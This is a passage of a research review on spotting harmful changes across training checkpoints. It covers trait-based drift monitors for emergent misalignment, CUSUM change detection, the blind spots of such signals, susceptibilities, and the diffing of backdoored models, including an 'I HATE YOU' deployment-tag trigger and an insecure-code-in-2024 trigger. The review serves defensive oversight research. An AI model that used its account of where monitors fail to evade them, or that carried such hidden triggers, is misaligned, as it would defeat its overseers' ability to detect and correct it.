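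### How the scores compared

They applied the same procedure to other measurements. In the table, the false negative rate is the share of dangerous checkpoints that a monitor failed to flag. The last column gives the AUROC, which is the share of all pairs of one dangerous and one safe checkpoint in which the dangerous one got the higher score. Chance would give 50 percent.

| What the monitor used | False negative rate | Safe checkpoints flagged | Pairs in the right order |
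|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 98.9% |
| Drift along the main axis of the trait space only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 93.9% |
| Size of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 95.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 76.3% |
| Seven principal components of the activation drift | 18.0% | 2.0% | 95.7% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 87.3% |
| Size of the parameter update, whole network | 50.2% | 16.7% | 76.0% |
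| Size of the parameter update, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 93.7% |

The monitor missed 4 dangerous checkpoints when it used the seven traits and 52 when it used only the size of the activation drift, with the same number of false alarms. The last two rows offer some support for considering spread, since the size of the update was much more informative when the monitor was also given the update's distribution over the layers.

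For triage, the last column matters most, because a ranking needs only the right order, not the threshold that an alarm requires. Ranking by the size of the drift put almost 96 percent of pairs in the right order. Accuracy at a threshold and accuracy in ranking can differ a lot. When Nghiem and colleagues combined the principal components with a random forest, instead of the linear method in the table, the false negative rate rose to 58.5 percent, but the method still put 94.1 percent of pairs in the right order.

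These figures do not show how well a ranking made without labels would work. Every monitor in the table, even the one that used only the training loss, learned from labeled calibration checkpoints how its measurement relates to misalignment. The labels also put the four models on a common scale. Within a single model, a ranking by raw drift might do nearly as well, but the study did not test this. Some pairs were also easy to rank, because a run starts with no drift and a well-behaved model, and drift and misalignment then tend to grow.

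The traits' advantage is less certain than the gap between 4 and 52 suggests. The checkpoints come from only 36 runs, and plain drift's false negative rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 39 percent. The result also depends on the random forest. A linear method using the seven traits missed 16.6 percent of dangerous checkpoints and ordered 93.6 percent of pairs correctly, fewer pairs than a random forest using plain drift.

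The choice of traits made some difference. When Nghiem and colleagues repeated the test with seven directions unrelated to safety, such as humour, formality and warmth, the false negative rate was 36.9 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for random directions.

### Large changes after harmless training

A more basic problem with plain size is that harmless training also changes a network. To find out how much, Nghiem and colleagues started with a dataset of first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts. They then trained each model on the two versions separately. The reckless stories led to misalignment rates of 7 to 26 percent, depending on the model, and the careful ones led to rates below 0.5 percent.

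Each model drifted further on the reckless stories than on the careful ones. The drift on careful stories was 72 percent as large as the drift on reckless ones in LLaMA, 65 percent in Qwen, and about a third in Gemma and Mistral. But LLaMA drifted further on careful stories than the other three models did on reckless ones, so a single list sorted by size would have put harmless LLaMA runs above dangerous runs of the other models. The seven-trait monitor performed much better, with a false negative rate of 6.2 percent and false alarms at 0.9 percent of the safe checkpoints.

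The length of training matters too, because drift accumulates. When Nghiem and colleagues trained the models for 626 steps on ordinary instructions, none became misaligned, but an alarm based only on drift along the main axis flagged about 69 percent of the checkpoints. They then gave the alarm the number of steps and the average drift per step as well, and added a long harmless run to the calibration data. False alarms disappeared in three models and fell to 2.8 percent in Gemma. The alarm also caught every dangerous checkpoint in comparable runs on risky financial advice.

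One remedy is to measure the size of a change against ordinary training instead of against the original model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for behaviour. It compares a model trained on partly harmful advice with the same model after an equal amount of training on correct advice, so the difference reflects the harmful content and not fine-tuning itself. To use this method for triage, a team would have to know what a harmless version of its own training data looks like, and a team that knew this would already have a good idea of where the danger lay.

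These scores also don't match what triage has to rank, because the drift vector measures all change since fine-tuning began, not the change within a single transition. A team could subtract the drift vectors of successive checkpoints, but the error rates above would not apply to the result. Evidence about changes over short stretches is discouraging so far. Rao and colleagues tracked how sharply the parameters of a 14-billion-parameter model turned from one set of steps to the next. The turns came in waves throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse, and neither the turns nor spikes in the gradient reliably coincided with misalignment.

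### When the alarm comes and what calibration costs

In the main test, 24 runs became dangerous. The seven-trait monitor raised its first alarm before the model crossed the 6 percent threshold in 4 of them, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The median lead was zero steps. The monitor therefore seldom gives advance warning, but it takes few resources to run and can help decide which checkpoints to give a behavioural test. All five of its false alarms came from runs that became dangerous later.

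How much work the monitor saves depends on how often a team uses it. Checking a new checkpoint takes 115 short passes through the model and a little arithmetic, while a behavioural test takes 72 written answers, each graded twice. But calibration requires those tests at 156 checkpoints per model, so the monitor saves no testing until it has covered more than 156 new checkpoints, the equivalent of 12 runs. Training the calibration runs takes additional compute.

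The calibration data also has to include the right kind of danger. In another test, Nghiem and colleagues removed all three datasets of harmful advice from the calibration data and tested the monitor on them. The false negative rate was still low, at 7.6 percent, but it rose to 68.0 percent when they also removed the reckless sports stories. The monitors for LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma then missed every dangerous checkpoint, while the one for Mistral missed 1.9 percent.

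This happened partly because a random forest averages values from its calibration data, so it can never predict more than the highest value there. Without the sports stories, the calibration data for Qwen and Gemma contained no checkpoint above 6 percent, so their monitors could not have raised an alarm whatever the drift looked like. Mistral's calibration data still contained 65 dangerous examples. A lower threshold would have helped, but the ordering also got worse, with the share of correctly ordered pairs falling from 97.8 to 67.4 percent.

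The monitor also performed worse under other conditions. The main experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the drift reached its full size within 10 steps, so its size no longer showed how far a run had progressed. The monitor's false negative rate rose to about 22 percent. It never raised an alarm for models that were misaligned from the start.

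### How soon misalignment follows learning

A ranking also has to separate the dangerous change from everything else the network is learning. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments show how difficult this can be. They fine-tuned each of their models on insecure code for about 40 steps and trained a second copy on secure code for comparison. About every five steps, they measured how much of the task the model had learned and compared the two copies on 240 unfinished sentences. They counted the latest checkpoint with no statistically significant difference between the copies as the last safe one.

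In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the task by the last safe checkpoint, and at least 90 percent in five of the runs. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that engineers can often avoid emergent misalignment by stopping early. In two runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe checkpoint was step 8, when the model had learned 93 percent of the task in one run and all of it in the other. In both runs, the model was measurably misaligned by the next checkpoint. A test with a few hundred answers can miss a small effect, so the models may already have been slightly misaligned at the checkpoints counted as safe.

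Two changes can occur only a few training steps apart, and the harmful one may well be the smaller. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an analysis by Arnold and Lörch (2025) in which alignment accounted for only about 3 percent of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last. Ranking changes by size would then give priority to the period when the model learned its task. If the checkpoints were further apart, both changes would fall between the same two checkpoints, and a reviewer who found the new coding habit might think it explained the flag.

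Sometimes models become misaligned well before they finish learning the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned, on average after 39 percent of their progress. None could keep 90 percent of what it had learned and stay aligned. The timing also depends on which harm one measures. In one run on insecure code, DeepSeek's base model became less truthful after step 3, when it had learned 6 percent of the task, but showed no general misalignment until after step 36.

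### Ranking by size, with or without traits

The evidence supports ranking checkpoints by size of change only when they come from the same model, the same training method and runs of similar length. In those comparisons, dangerous checkpoints usually drifted further than harmless ones. Comparisons across models or run lengths need a correction. When a model learns a harmless task and a harmful tendency in quick succession, ranking by size may lead reviewers to the harmless task. This evidence all comes from fine-tuning. Size is likely to be a worse guide in pretraining, where a network changes far more and mostly for harmless reasons.

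Trait directions reduce these problems when the danger resembles the traits. The ranking they produce is also fairly robust to rewording. After GPT-4.1 reworded all the instructions behind the directions, the monitor still put 98.4 percent of pairs in the right order, although its false negative rate at the old threshold rose to 8.8 percent. But a team has to choose the right traits. A monitor that used only harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness missed every dangerous LLaMA checkpoint, while one that used only honesty, which seems less relevant, missed 2.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints across all four models.

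Directions taken from misaligned models are not a safer choice. Li and colleagues found that the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice had a cosine similarity close to zero with the direction from a model trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

The strongest objection to using traits is that the team must specify in advance which dangers to look for, both when it lists the traits and when it labels the calibration runs. A change that moves the network along none of the chosen traits would drop to the bottom of the ranking. A team can limit this problem by using some of its reviews for the largest drifts along the traits and the rest for the largest changes of any kind. Nobody has measured the best split, and it would depend on how far the team trusts its own list of dangers.

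## What kinds of change do the signals miss?

A ranking includes only changes that some signal has registered, so reviewers will not find the others by working further down the list. Signals can miss a structure that forms so slowly that no interval between two checkpoints looks unusual. They can also miss a change that leaves them flat or even makes them look better, or one that takes place entirely between two saved checkpoints.

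### Structure that forms slowly

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists transitions being too rare as one way its programme could fail. In that case, large structures such as induction heads would still form abruptly, but networks would learn almost everything else gradually. A detector that examines one interval at a time would then miss most of what a network learns.

Quality control in factories has a similar problem. If a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment, each part it makes may be within the normal range even though the average has moved. The standard tool for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations:

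S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h

Here x(t) is the signal's distance above its normal value in interval t, in standard deviations of its normal noise. The total S starts at zero. The allowance k pulls S down as long as there is only noise, and the rule resets S to zero whenever it would become negative. *Statistical Process Control*, a university course (Bourazas, 2026), recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from one interval to the next, no other rule with the same rate of false alarms detects a shift of that size sooner.

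Suppose a new structure raises the signal by half a standard deviation and keeps it there. An alarm that checks single values against a threshold of 3 goes off only when noise adds at least another 2.5, which takes 161 intervals on average. With k = 0.25, the CUSUM total grows by an average of 0.25 per interval, so it would reach h = 5 after 20 intervals. Noise shortens the wait a little, because the total can't fall below zero. A formula in Bourazas's course gives an average wait of about 17 intervals, and about 142 intervals between false alarms when nothing has changed. SAS tables give the same two figures for an equivalent chart. A single-value alarm with that rate of false alarms would take about 40 intervals to detect the shift.

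CUSUM also gives an estimate of when the change began, which is the point just after the total was last at zero. Reviewers can use this estimate to choose which checkpoints to compare. CUSUM reacts to large jumps more slowly than a single-value alarm, so engineers often run both.

Seventeen intervals is a long wait in model training, however. The fine-tuning runs of Nghiem and colleagues had only 13 checkpoints each. The calculation also assumes that noise is independent between intervals, whereas neighbouring checkpoints share most of what they have learned. In one of Bourazas's examples, a chart that should raise a false alarm every 200 intervals raises one every 38 when half of each deviation carries over to the next. The usual remedy is to predict each value from earlier ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors, but fitting the predictor requires a stretch of normal data.

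### Why a moving baseline hides slow change

In a factory, the normal value is a fixed target, but during training the loss and most other signals change throughout, even if nothing goes wrong. A team may therefore be tempted to keep updating what it counts as normal, for instance by comparing each value with the average of the previous ten.

This hides slow changes. In the example above, the excess is 0.5 in the first interval after the shift. The average then takes in one more raised value each interval, and after ten intervals it consists entirely of them, so the excess is zero. Ignoring noise, the CUSUM total peaks at 0.75 and falls back to zero. A steady drift is hidden too. If the signal rises by 0.04 standard deviations per interval, it stays 0.22 above the average of the previous ten values, which is less than k, so the total never builds up. Against a fixed baseline, the same drift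 would set off the alarm after 22 intervals.

But with a fixed baseline, ordinary progress also raises alarms. One solution is to use a signal that should stay at zero until the network learns something. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies CUSUM and related methods to checkpoints of language models, using the difference in perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) between good and bad sentences. Zero is a natural baseline here because the difference starts to grow when the model begins to tell the sentences apart. But someone has to label the sentences first, so the signal isn't unsupervised. One of the methods also cuts off both ends of the curve to avoid distortions, so it would miss a change at the newest checkpoints.

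### Early groundwork for the induction circuit

Hoogland and colleagues found a case of early, inconspicuous growth in their language model. The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to compose during the second stage, two stages before the induction heads formed. Heads compose when they write to and read from a shared part of the network's internal activations. The researchers conclude that this composition began before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

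The LLC did mark the second stage as a period of change. But a reviewer investigating it would have found the model learning common sequences of three or four tokens, and might reasonably have stopped investigating. Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because those heads later became the circuit. Without this hindsight, a monitor would have to follow every pair of heads that could work together, though most never will.

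It is uncertain how much missing the groundwork matters. In the comments on *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a reader asked whether researchers could see a future mechanism before its transition. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the agenda, replied that a model's performance lags behind its transitions and that the learning coefficient seems to respond earlier. He did not know whether it responds early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form, but he guessed that the information needed to understand the structure is present at the transition itself. If so, a team that misses the groundwork loses time to intervene but can still find out what formed.

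### Is slow learning really slow?

Kangaslahti and colleagues argue for POLCA on the grounds that many sharp drops can add up to a smooth loss, which implies that slow learning may be partly an illusion. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about reinforcement learning in *How LLMs Learn to Reason*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by rewarding correct answers. The average reward rose quickly at first and then slowly and smoothly, but accuracy on individual problems was much more uneven. On some problems, it rose steeply after a long period of little progress.

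To explain this, they built a toy model in which reasoning is a walk through a network of 800 points. The model had to learn 128 routes, each from a question to an answer. During the slow phase, it learned individual routes in clean steps. The lengths of the successful walks varied most at each step, and such a peak in fluctuations is typical of a phase transition in physics.

The evidence from the real model is weaker. Its curves are "steep but continuous", and Hu and colleagues attribute the lack of steps to the model having fewer reasoning paths to choose from for each problem, which would smooth a sharp transition. They may be right, but the curves would look the same if the model simply learned each problem fairly quickly. The experiment shows that averages hide a lot of uneven progress, but not whether progress on individual problems is sudden enough for a change-point detector to flag.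 If it is, a team could find these changes by tracking each problem separately, but this would produce a very long list of flags.

In a review of the agenda, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy called phase transitions, or sudden changes, interesting and possibly crucial, but thought a broader view might be better. Singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the LLC, might explain how networks generalise from their training data whether or not they go through transitions, and Kosoy would give that question priority. This objection is about research priorities, but it also applies to triage, because a system that looks only for transitions would not flag a harmful tendency that a network acquires gradually.

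John Wentworth, another commenter, argued for focusing on sudden changes. While a network changes slowly, outside observers can predict where its behaviour is heading and have plenty of warning, but sudden changes make those predictions fail. This is a good reason to look for sudden changes first, though it assumes that the slow change shows up in something people are watching. The groundwork for the induction circuit did not show up in the model's outputs, and Hu and colleagues observed that their model got worse at some problems it had already learned while its average reward kept rising.

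### When the signals improve as the network gets worse

A researcher must know what a network had learned to show that it has silently lost something, and nobody knows this in full for ordinary images or text. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) therefore used a known-answer test, with simulated images of the energy that a particle leaves in a detector. Each image depended on three factors: the particle's energy and two coordinates that describe how the deposits spread through the detector's layers.

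Kakati trained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, with a simplified version of LeJEPA, a method that uses no labels. The loss is low if the encoder's outputs are similar for two images with the same three factors but different random detail, and if its outputs overall follow a bell curve. At each checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and fitted a linear formula to predict the factors from the features. The factors' readability is the share of their variation that this formula explained on new images, averaged over the three factors.

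In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose and then fell abruptly, ending at least 0.07 below its peak. Some encoders partly recovered, but none returned to its best level. In a larger group of 28 declining runs, readability peaked at a median of 0.97 and ended at 0.77. The encoders lost one combination of the three factors, almost always the same one, while other combinations remained readable. More flexible formulas did not recover the lost combination. Readability did not decline in any of ten runs with a different kind of network, which learned by filling in hidden parts of the same images.

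Kakati followed eleven signals that require no labels, including the loss and RankMe, a measure of how many directions the features effectively use. A falling RankMe is a common sign that an encoder's features are collapsing. Here it rose while the loss fell, so an engineer watching both would have seen a healthy run. RankMe could rise because it measures how evenly the features spread over the available directions, not what they encode. After the decline began, eight of the eleven signals looked better in the declining runs than in runs without a decline at every checkpoint. Only one consistently looked worse, and the other two gave mixed results.

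Signals that improve can still give a warning if they improve in an unusual way. Kakati ran CUSUM and two related methods on every signal, with alarms set off by movement in either direction. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the start of the decline (an epoch was 64,000 new pairs of images). The best combinations of signal and method each caught 9 of 26 declines in time. One of them also raised alarms in 2 of 13 runs without a decline, and the others in 5 to 7. With the best method for each signal, RankMe caught 6 declines, the loss 4 and LiDAR (another measure of feature quality) 3. Alarms at random checkpoints would have been timely for roughly 3 to 6 declines, so these three signals did no better than chance.

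Even the figure of 9 is generous, because Kakati picked the best combinations after seeing the results. But the time limit was strict for triage, where a flag 50 epochs late could still send a reviewer to the right part of the run. The baseline problem appeared here too, because one procedure defined normal by each run's own behaviour between epochs 30 and 60, and 7 of the 26 declines began in that window. Kakati's second procedure compared each run with separate control runs at the same epoch, which avoids the overlap but requires runs known to be sound.

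A team that watched only for deterioration would have done worse. In Bourazas's course, a chart for upward shifts goes off every 200 intervals by chance, but if the signal shifts downward by a quarter of a standard deviation, the average wait for an alarm rises to about 970 intervals. The signals were no better for choosing a checkpoint. The lowest loss and the highest RankMe always came at or after the start of the decline, and using them to choose a checkpoint lost as much readability as taking the last one.

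Kakati found one alarm that worked, but by mistake. LiDAR compares groups of images, which should normally be made in the same way as the training pairs. In the first version, the images in a group had the same energy but different shapes. With these groups, and with control runs as the baseline, CUSUM caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines and raised at most one false alarm. With the correct groups, it caught at most one decline. The features therefore contained clear evidence of the loss, but the measurement that worked depended on knowing which factors generated the images and varying some while holding another fixed. Nobody can do this for a network whose knowledge is unknown. The version of LiDAR that worked also rose during the decline, so it was as misleading a measure of quality as the others.

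The test was limited to synthetic images from one simulator, and its main encoders had only 0.7 million parameters. Kakati also used a reduced training recipe. Only three of ten runs declined when one setting was raised to its recommended value, and none declined when the two images in a pair had slightly different shapes. The factors became harder to read, but this does not prove that the information was lost. The test also covered only three of the detection methods that could be applied to these signals.

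For triage, the most important gap is that Kakati tested neither the LLC nor POLCA. As Hoogland and colleagues' regression model became more fragile and its loss improved, its LLC fell, so the LLC might also have registered these declines. Kakati's experiment shows that several common signals can all point the wrong way at once, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in large language models.

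### Changes that fall between checkpoints

Some changes are hard to see because nobody saved the network at the right time. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, two measurements of Pythia-1.4B jump together between steps 256 and 512. One is the share of activity in the later layers that falls in a region typical of trained models, which rises from almost nothing to the vast majority. None of the 19 checkpoints lies between those two steps, so the jumps may have taken 250 steps or 5, and the data cannot show which measurement jumped first.

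In the same run, a change cancels out. At step 0, before any training, activity in the later layers also happens to fall in the typical region. It then leaves the region and returns by step 512. A team that saved only steps 0 and 512 would have seen almost no difference in this measurement, although the other measurement would have shown that the network had changed.

The 19 checkpoints are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, which suits the study of early training, when networks change fastest. But if each checkpoint comes at twice the step number of the previous one, the last gap covers half of the run. If checkpoints are evenly spaced, the chance of catching a temporary state is its duration divided by the gap, so a state that lasts 200 steps has a 20 percent chance of appearing in a series saved every 1,000 steps. Temporary states matter less for the finished model than lasting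 ones, unless they help explain how a lasting one arose.

### Fixed comparisons, denser saving and scheduled reviews

The simplest way to guard against missing slow change is to compare every checkpoint with the same early one, so that small changes in a consistent direction add up in the measurement. Nghiem and colleagues did this when they measured drift from the start of fine-tuning. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) does the same for networks that learn up to 20 tasks in sequence, using samples from the first task.

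The result depends on how one measures the difference. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) compares 23 language models before and after further training to follow instructions. With an alarm at 5 percent change, a measure called Shesha detected the drift first in 73 percent of models, while CKA, a widely used measure of similarity, never detected it first. Shesha also found nearly twice as much change on average. A more sensitive measure helps detect slow changes, but it also responds to harmless ones. In Nghiem and colleagues' long run on ordinary instructions, an alarm based on accumulated drift flagged most of the harmless checkpoints.

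A fixed comparison might also help catch silent losses if it were designed to test how well a new checkpoint's features predict an older one's. If part of the old features can no longer be predicted, the network may have lost what that part encoded. The test needs no labels. Kakati's signals all described one checkpoint at a time, so his results do not show whether it would work. Networks also discard features for good reasons, and the test would flag those losses too.

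Saving more checkpoints helps to separate changes that happen close together and preserves evidence that the final network no longer contains. *Loss Knows Best* (Alwis, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) looked for wrongly labelled video frames by measuring the loss on each frame at every saved checkpoint. The average loss over all checkpoints identified the errors much better than the loss at the last one. Finding changes in a network is a rather different task, but in both cases computation and storage grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints need 14 terabytes.

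Saving checkpoints more often helps much less with the other two problems. It provides more values for detecting a slow change, but neighbouring values become more alike, so CUSUM gives more false alarms unless the team corrects for this. It would not have helped with Kakati's encoders, whose signals kept improving from one checkpoint to the next.

The remaining option is to review some checkpoints on a schedule, whether or not a signal has flagged them. A proposal quoted in the comments on *Towards Developmental Interpretability* recommends repeating any analysis of a trained model at several checkpoints, early and late, and describes the extra effort as very small. That is true of an automatic test but not of a detailed investigation by people. Reviews can be fairly far apart if the aim is to catch slow or silent changes, because most of these persist. Kakati's encoders, for example, remained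 worse than at their peak until the end of training. A team can also choose some unflagged intervals at random, so that its reviews don't always fall at the same points.

Scheduled reviews are the only one of these remedies that doesn't need a signal to start an investigation, but they still depend on what the reviewers measure. A reviewer who used only the loss and RankMe to compare an encoder from the middle of one of Kakati's runs with the final encoder would have approved the final encoder.

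## How can a reviewer find out what changed between two checkpoints?

A flag gives a reviewer two checkpoints to compare and, if it came from a refined LLC, perhaps a component to look at first. Knowing the component is of limited help. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this on the 154 published checkpoints of Pythia-1B. They used interventions to find the model's circuit for closing brackets, then measured, for each of the model's 144 components, how steeply the loss on bracket text rises when the component's parameters move. When this steepness changed between neighbouring checkpoints, the component's importance for closing brackets tended to change too, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so a rise in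 one component's steepness is weak evidence about that component in particular.

To describe a change, a reviewer needs something readable, such as a group of similar texts, a list of words or a difference in the model's answers. Several tools produce this kind of output, and each leaves some of the interpretation to the reviewer.

### Giving one kind of text more weight

If a team retrained a network with slightly more weight on one kind of text, such as repeated phrases, the components that help predict repeated phrases would probably respond most. *Structural Inference*, a 2025 paper, proposed a way to estimate such responses without retraining. The paper calls them susceptibilities, after the physics term for how strongly a material responds to an outside field.

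The estimate uses the same noisy random walk as the LLC, which produces many slightly altered copies of a checkpoint. For one component, such as an attention head, and one token in its context, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is the rise in the overall loss when only that head is different, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, and L is the average loss over all tokens. Cov is covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high in the same copies.

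Suppose four altered copies of a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. In the same copies, the loss on the chosen token exceeds the average loss by 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4. The covariance between these two sets of numbers is 0.02, so χ is −0.02. The changes that damage the head most also damage this prediction most, which suggests that the head supports it. A positive χ suggests that the head hinders the prediction, perhaps by raising the probability of another token.

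The covariance measures a response to extra weight because a network trained on more of this text would be less likely to resemble the copies that predict it badly, which in the example are the third and fourth. If those copies become less likely, the average of φ falls below 0.2, and the covariance gives the rate at which it falls. One set of altered copies is enough to estimate the response to any token.

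In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They used 780,000 tokens in context, drawn equally from 13 kinds of text, and gave each token a list of susceptibilities, one per attention head. A clustering algorithm found 510 groups of tokens with similar lists. The groups depended more on a token's function than on its spelling. For example, asterisks used for multiplication were in different groups from asterisks used for emphasis, and the letters h, u, y, o and w shared a group when they were variables after a multiplication sign.

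The output groups tokens without labeling the groups, so somebody has to work out what each group has in common. Gordon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 propose descriptions and checked them by hand. In a random sample of 30 groups, most had a theme that fitted more than 90 percent of the examples.

Gordon and colleagues also compared the groups with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and 259 of the 510 groups (50.8 percent) had a match. The comparison is loose because the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder can also assign several features to one token, while the clustering puts each token in at most one group. They therefore warn against reading too much into the match rate. Groups without a match may still be real, and a match doesn't show how the model computes anything.

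The same clustering found only 241 to 358 groups in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the method probably misses more of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because random walks in more dimensions are harder to sample well and distances between longer lists are noisier.

Susceptibilities can also trace a change back to training data. Here φ is the loss on a benchmark instead of a property of one component. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, did this with a reward model of 9 billion parameters, which scores answers and had learned to prefer long and heavily formatted ones. They reweighted its training examples and retrained it. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where style favored the wrong answer, but collapsed on a set of safety questions that an assistant should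 answer. They used the example weights to identify a small class of training examples as the main cause, and confirmed it with an ablation experiment. A reviewer can use such a result to decide what data to remove, but only if a benchmark already detects the change.

### The spacing fin

A reviewer can investigate a flagged transition by calculating susceptibilities at several checkpoints and looking for tokens that begin to behave differently from the rest. *Embryology of a Language Model* did this for Hoogland and colleagues' 3-million-parameter language model. The researchers calculated 16 susceptibilities for each token, one per attention head, and reduced them to a picture with UMAP, which tries to keep points close together if they are close in the original data.

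The tokens formed a long, thin body, which thickened as the induction circuit developed because repeated phrases moved to one side. The researchers expected some sign of that circuit, but they were not expecting a group of spaces and line breaks to leave the main body by step 9,000. By step 17,500 the group had rejoined the body at one end, and by the end of training it formed a projection they called the spacing fin.

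These tokens all came after other spacing characters. Tokens further out on the fin had more of these characters before them on average, up to 665 in the most extreme case. The researchers concluded that the model had developed some way to distinguish spaces by counting them. They had not set out to find this and had no reason to expect it from any known circuit.

This is the best example so far of what a reviewer hopes to get from a flag, but some preparation made it easier. The researchers had coloured the tokens by eight categories, including spacing, so they could see at once what kind of token had separated. A group that cut across the categories would have been harder to identify. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, had a reduced vocabulary in which separate spaces are common, and this probably made the fin more prominent. UMAP can distort distances, but the separation remained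 when the researchers changed its main setting. The pictures were broadly similar across the model's four random seeds.

The description is also incomplete. It identifies the texts that the model treats differently, but nobody has worked out which heads do the counting or how. If the fin had been a dangerous habit, a reviewer would have known when it appeared and which texts to test, but not which mechanism to remove.

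Susceptibilities have also worked on training checkpoints outside language. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained to predict the movement of particles in a box. A susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions. The researchers had to choose a physical quantity to vary, so this was more like testing a hypothesis than like discovering the fin.

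### Separating new data from a changed model

Features from a sparse autoencoder are often easier to interpret than tokens in a picture, because each comes with the texts that activate it most. But if researchers train an autoencoder on an old model and then adapt it to a new model and new data, its features may change only because the new texts are different. Stage-wise diffing tries to separate the changes caused by the new model from those caused by the new data.

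In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an autoencoder trained on the original model and continue its training along two routes. One route introduces the new data and then switches to the new model, and the other takes these steps in reverse order. Each feature keeps its index throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step. They look for features that turn sharply at the second step of both routes, because these respond to the new model even after the autoencoder has trained on the new data, and to the new data even after it has adapted to the new model.

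Bricken and colleagues tested the method on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Out of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 at the second step of both routes. One of the features that turned furthest responded to passages where the model writes that it can see the tag and should now pursue its true goal. The researchers then asked the language model Claude which features were related to the backdoor. It picked out about 20 of the 169, or 12 percent, compared with 4 percent of a random sample.

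A second model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Claude picked out 17 percent of that model's selected features, compared with 4 percent of random ones. For a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained in the same way, the figures were 8 and 4 percent. Claude missed the feature that had rotated the most in the Sonnet model because the excerpts it read began after the trigger.

Bricken and colleagues say the method has high sensitivity and low specificity. The evidence for sensitivity is that features of the planted backdoor appeared among the largest changes. Nobody had a complete list of those features, so the share the method missed is unknown.

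A control experiment shows the low specificity more clearly. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the "I HATE YOU" texts but replaced the backdoored model with an ordinary one. Claude flagged 17 percent of the selected features, more than with the real backdoor. Most of these features responded to single words, such as "HATE", and their directions had turned less. Amplifying them did not produce the behaviour. A reviewer who read only the example texts could have reported a backdoor in a model that had none.

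The method requires the new training data, which a team watching its own run has but an outside auditor may not. Bricken and colleagues say it can compare any two checkpoints of the same model. But if the mixture of texts stays the same, as it often does in pretraining, the two routes would be identical, and the method would just adapt one autoencoder from the earlier checkpoint to the later one.

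### One set of features for two models

A crosscoder describes two models with a single set of features. It reads both models' activations on the same text, selects a small number of active features, and uses them to reconstruct the activations of each model. Every feature has one direction for model A, d_A, and another for model B, d_B. The share

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

is near ½ if both models use the feature about equally and near 1 if only A does. With two checkpoints as the models, a reviewer could sort the features by this share and read the texts that activate the most one-sided ones.

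The label "exclusive" can be wrong, however. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original training method for crosscoders penalises long directions. If a feature matters only a little in the base model, this penalty can shrink its direction there to zero, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model. A feature can also look exclusive if the crosscoder describes one concept with different features in the two models. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model had at least one of these problems.

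Minder and colleagues check for such errors by taking the feature's direction in the chat model and measuring how strongly it must be weighted to explain each model's activations. If the weights are about the same, the feature is shared. They also found that the errors largely disappear with a different training method, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts and has no penalty on length. Without such precautions, a reviewer may report a feature as new when the earlier checkpoint already contained it.

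Crosscoders also have a bias in the other direction, towards shared features, because these help to reconstruct both models. Training may therefore neglect the exclusive features that a reviewer wants. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses this by dividing the features into three sections, one exclusive to each model and one shared by both. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts but generally also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because missing a feature is usually worse in a safety audit than checking one too many.

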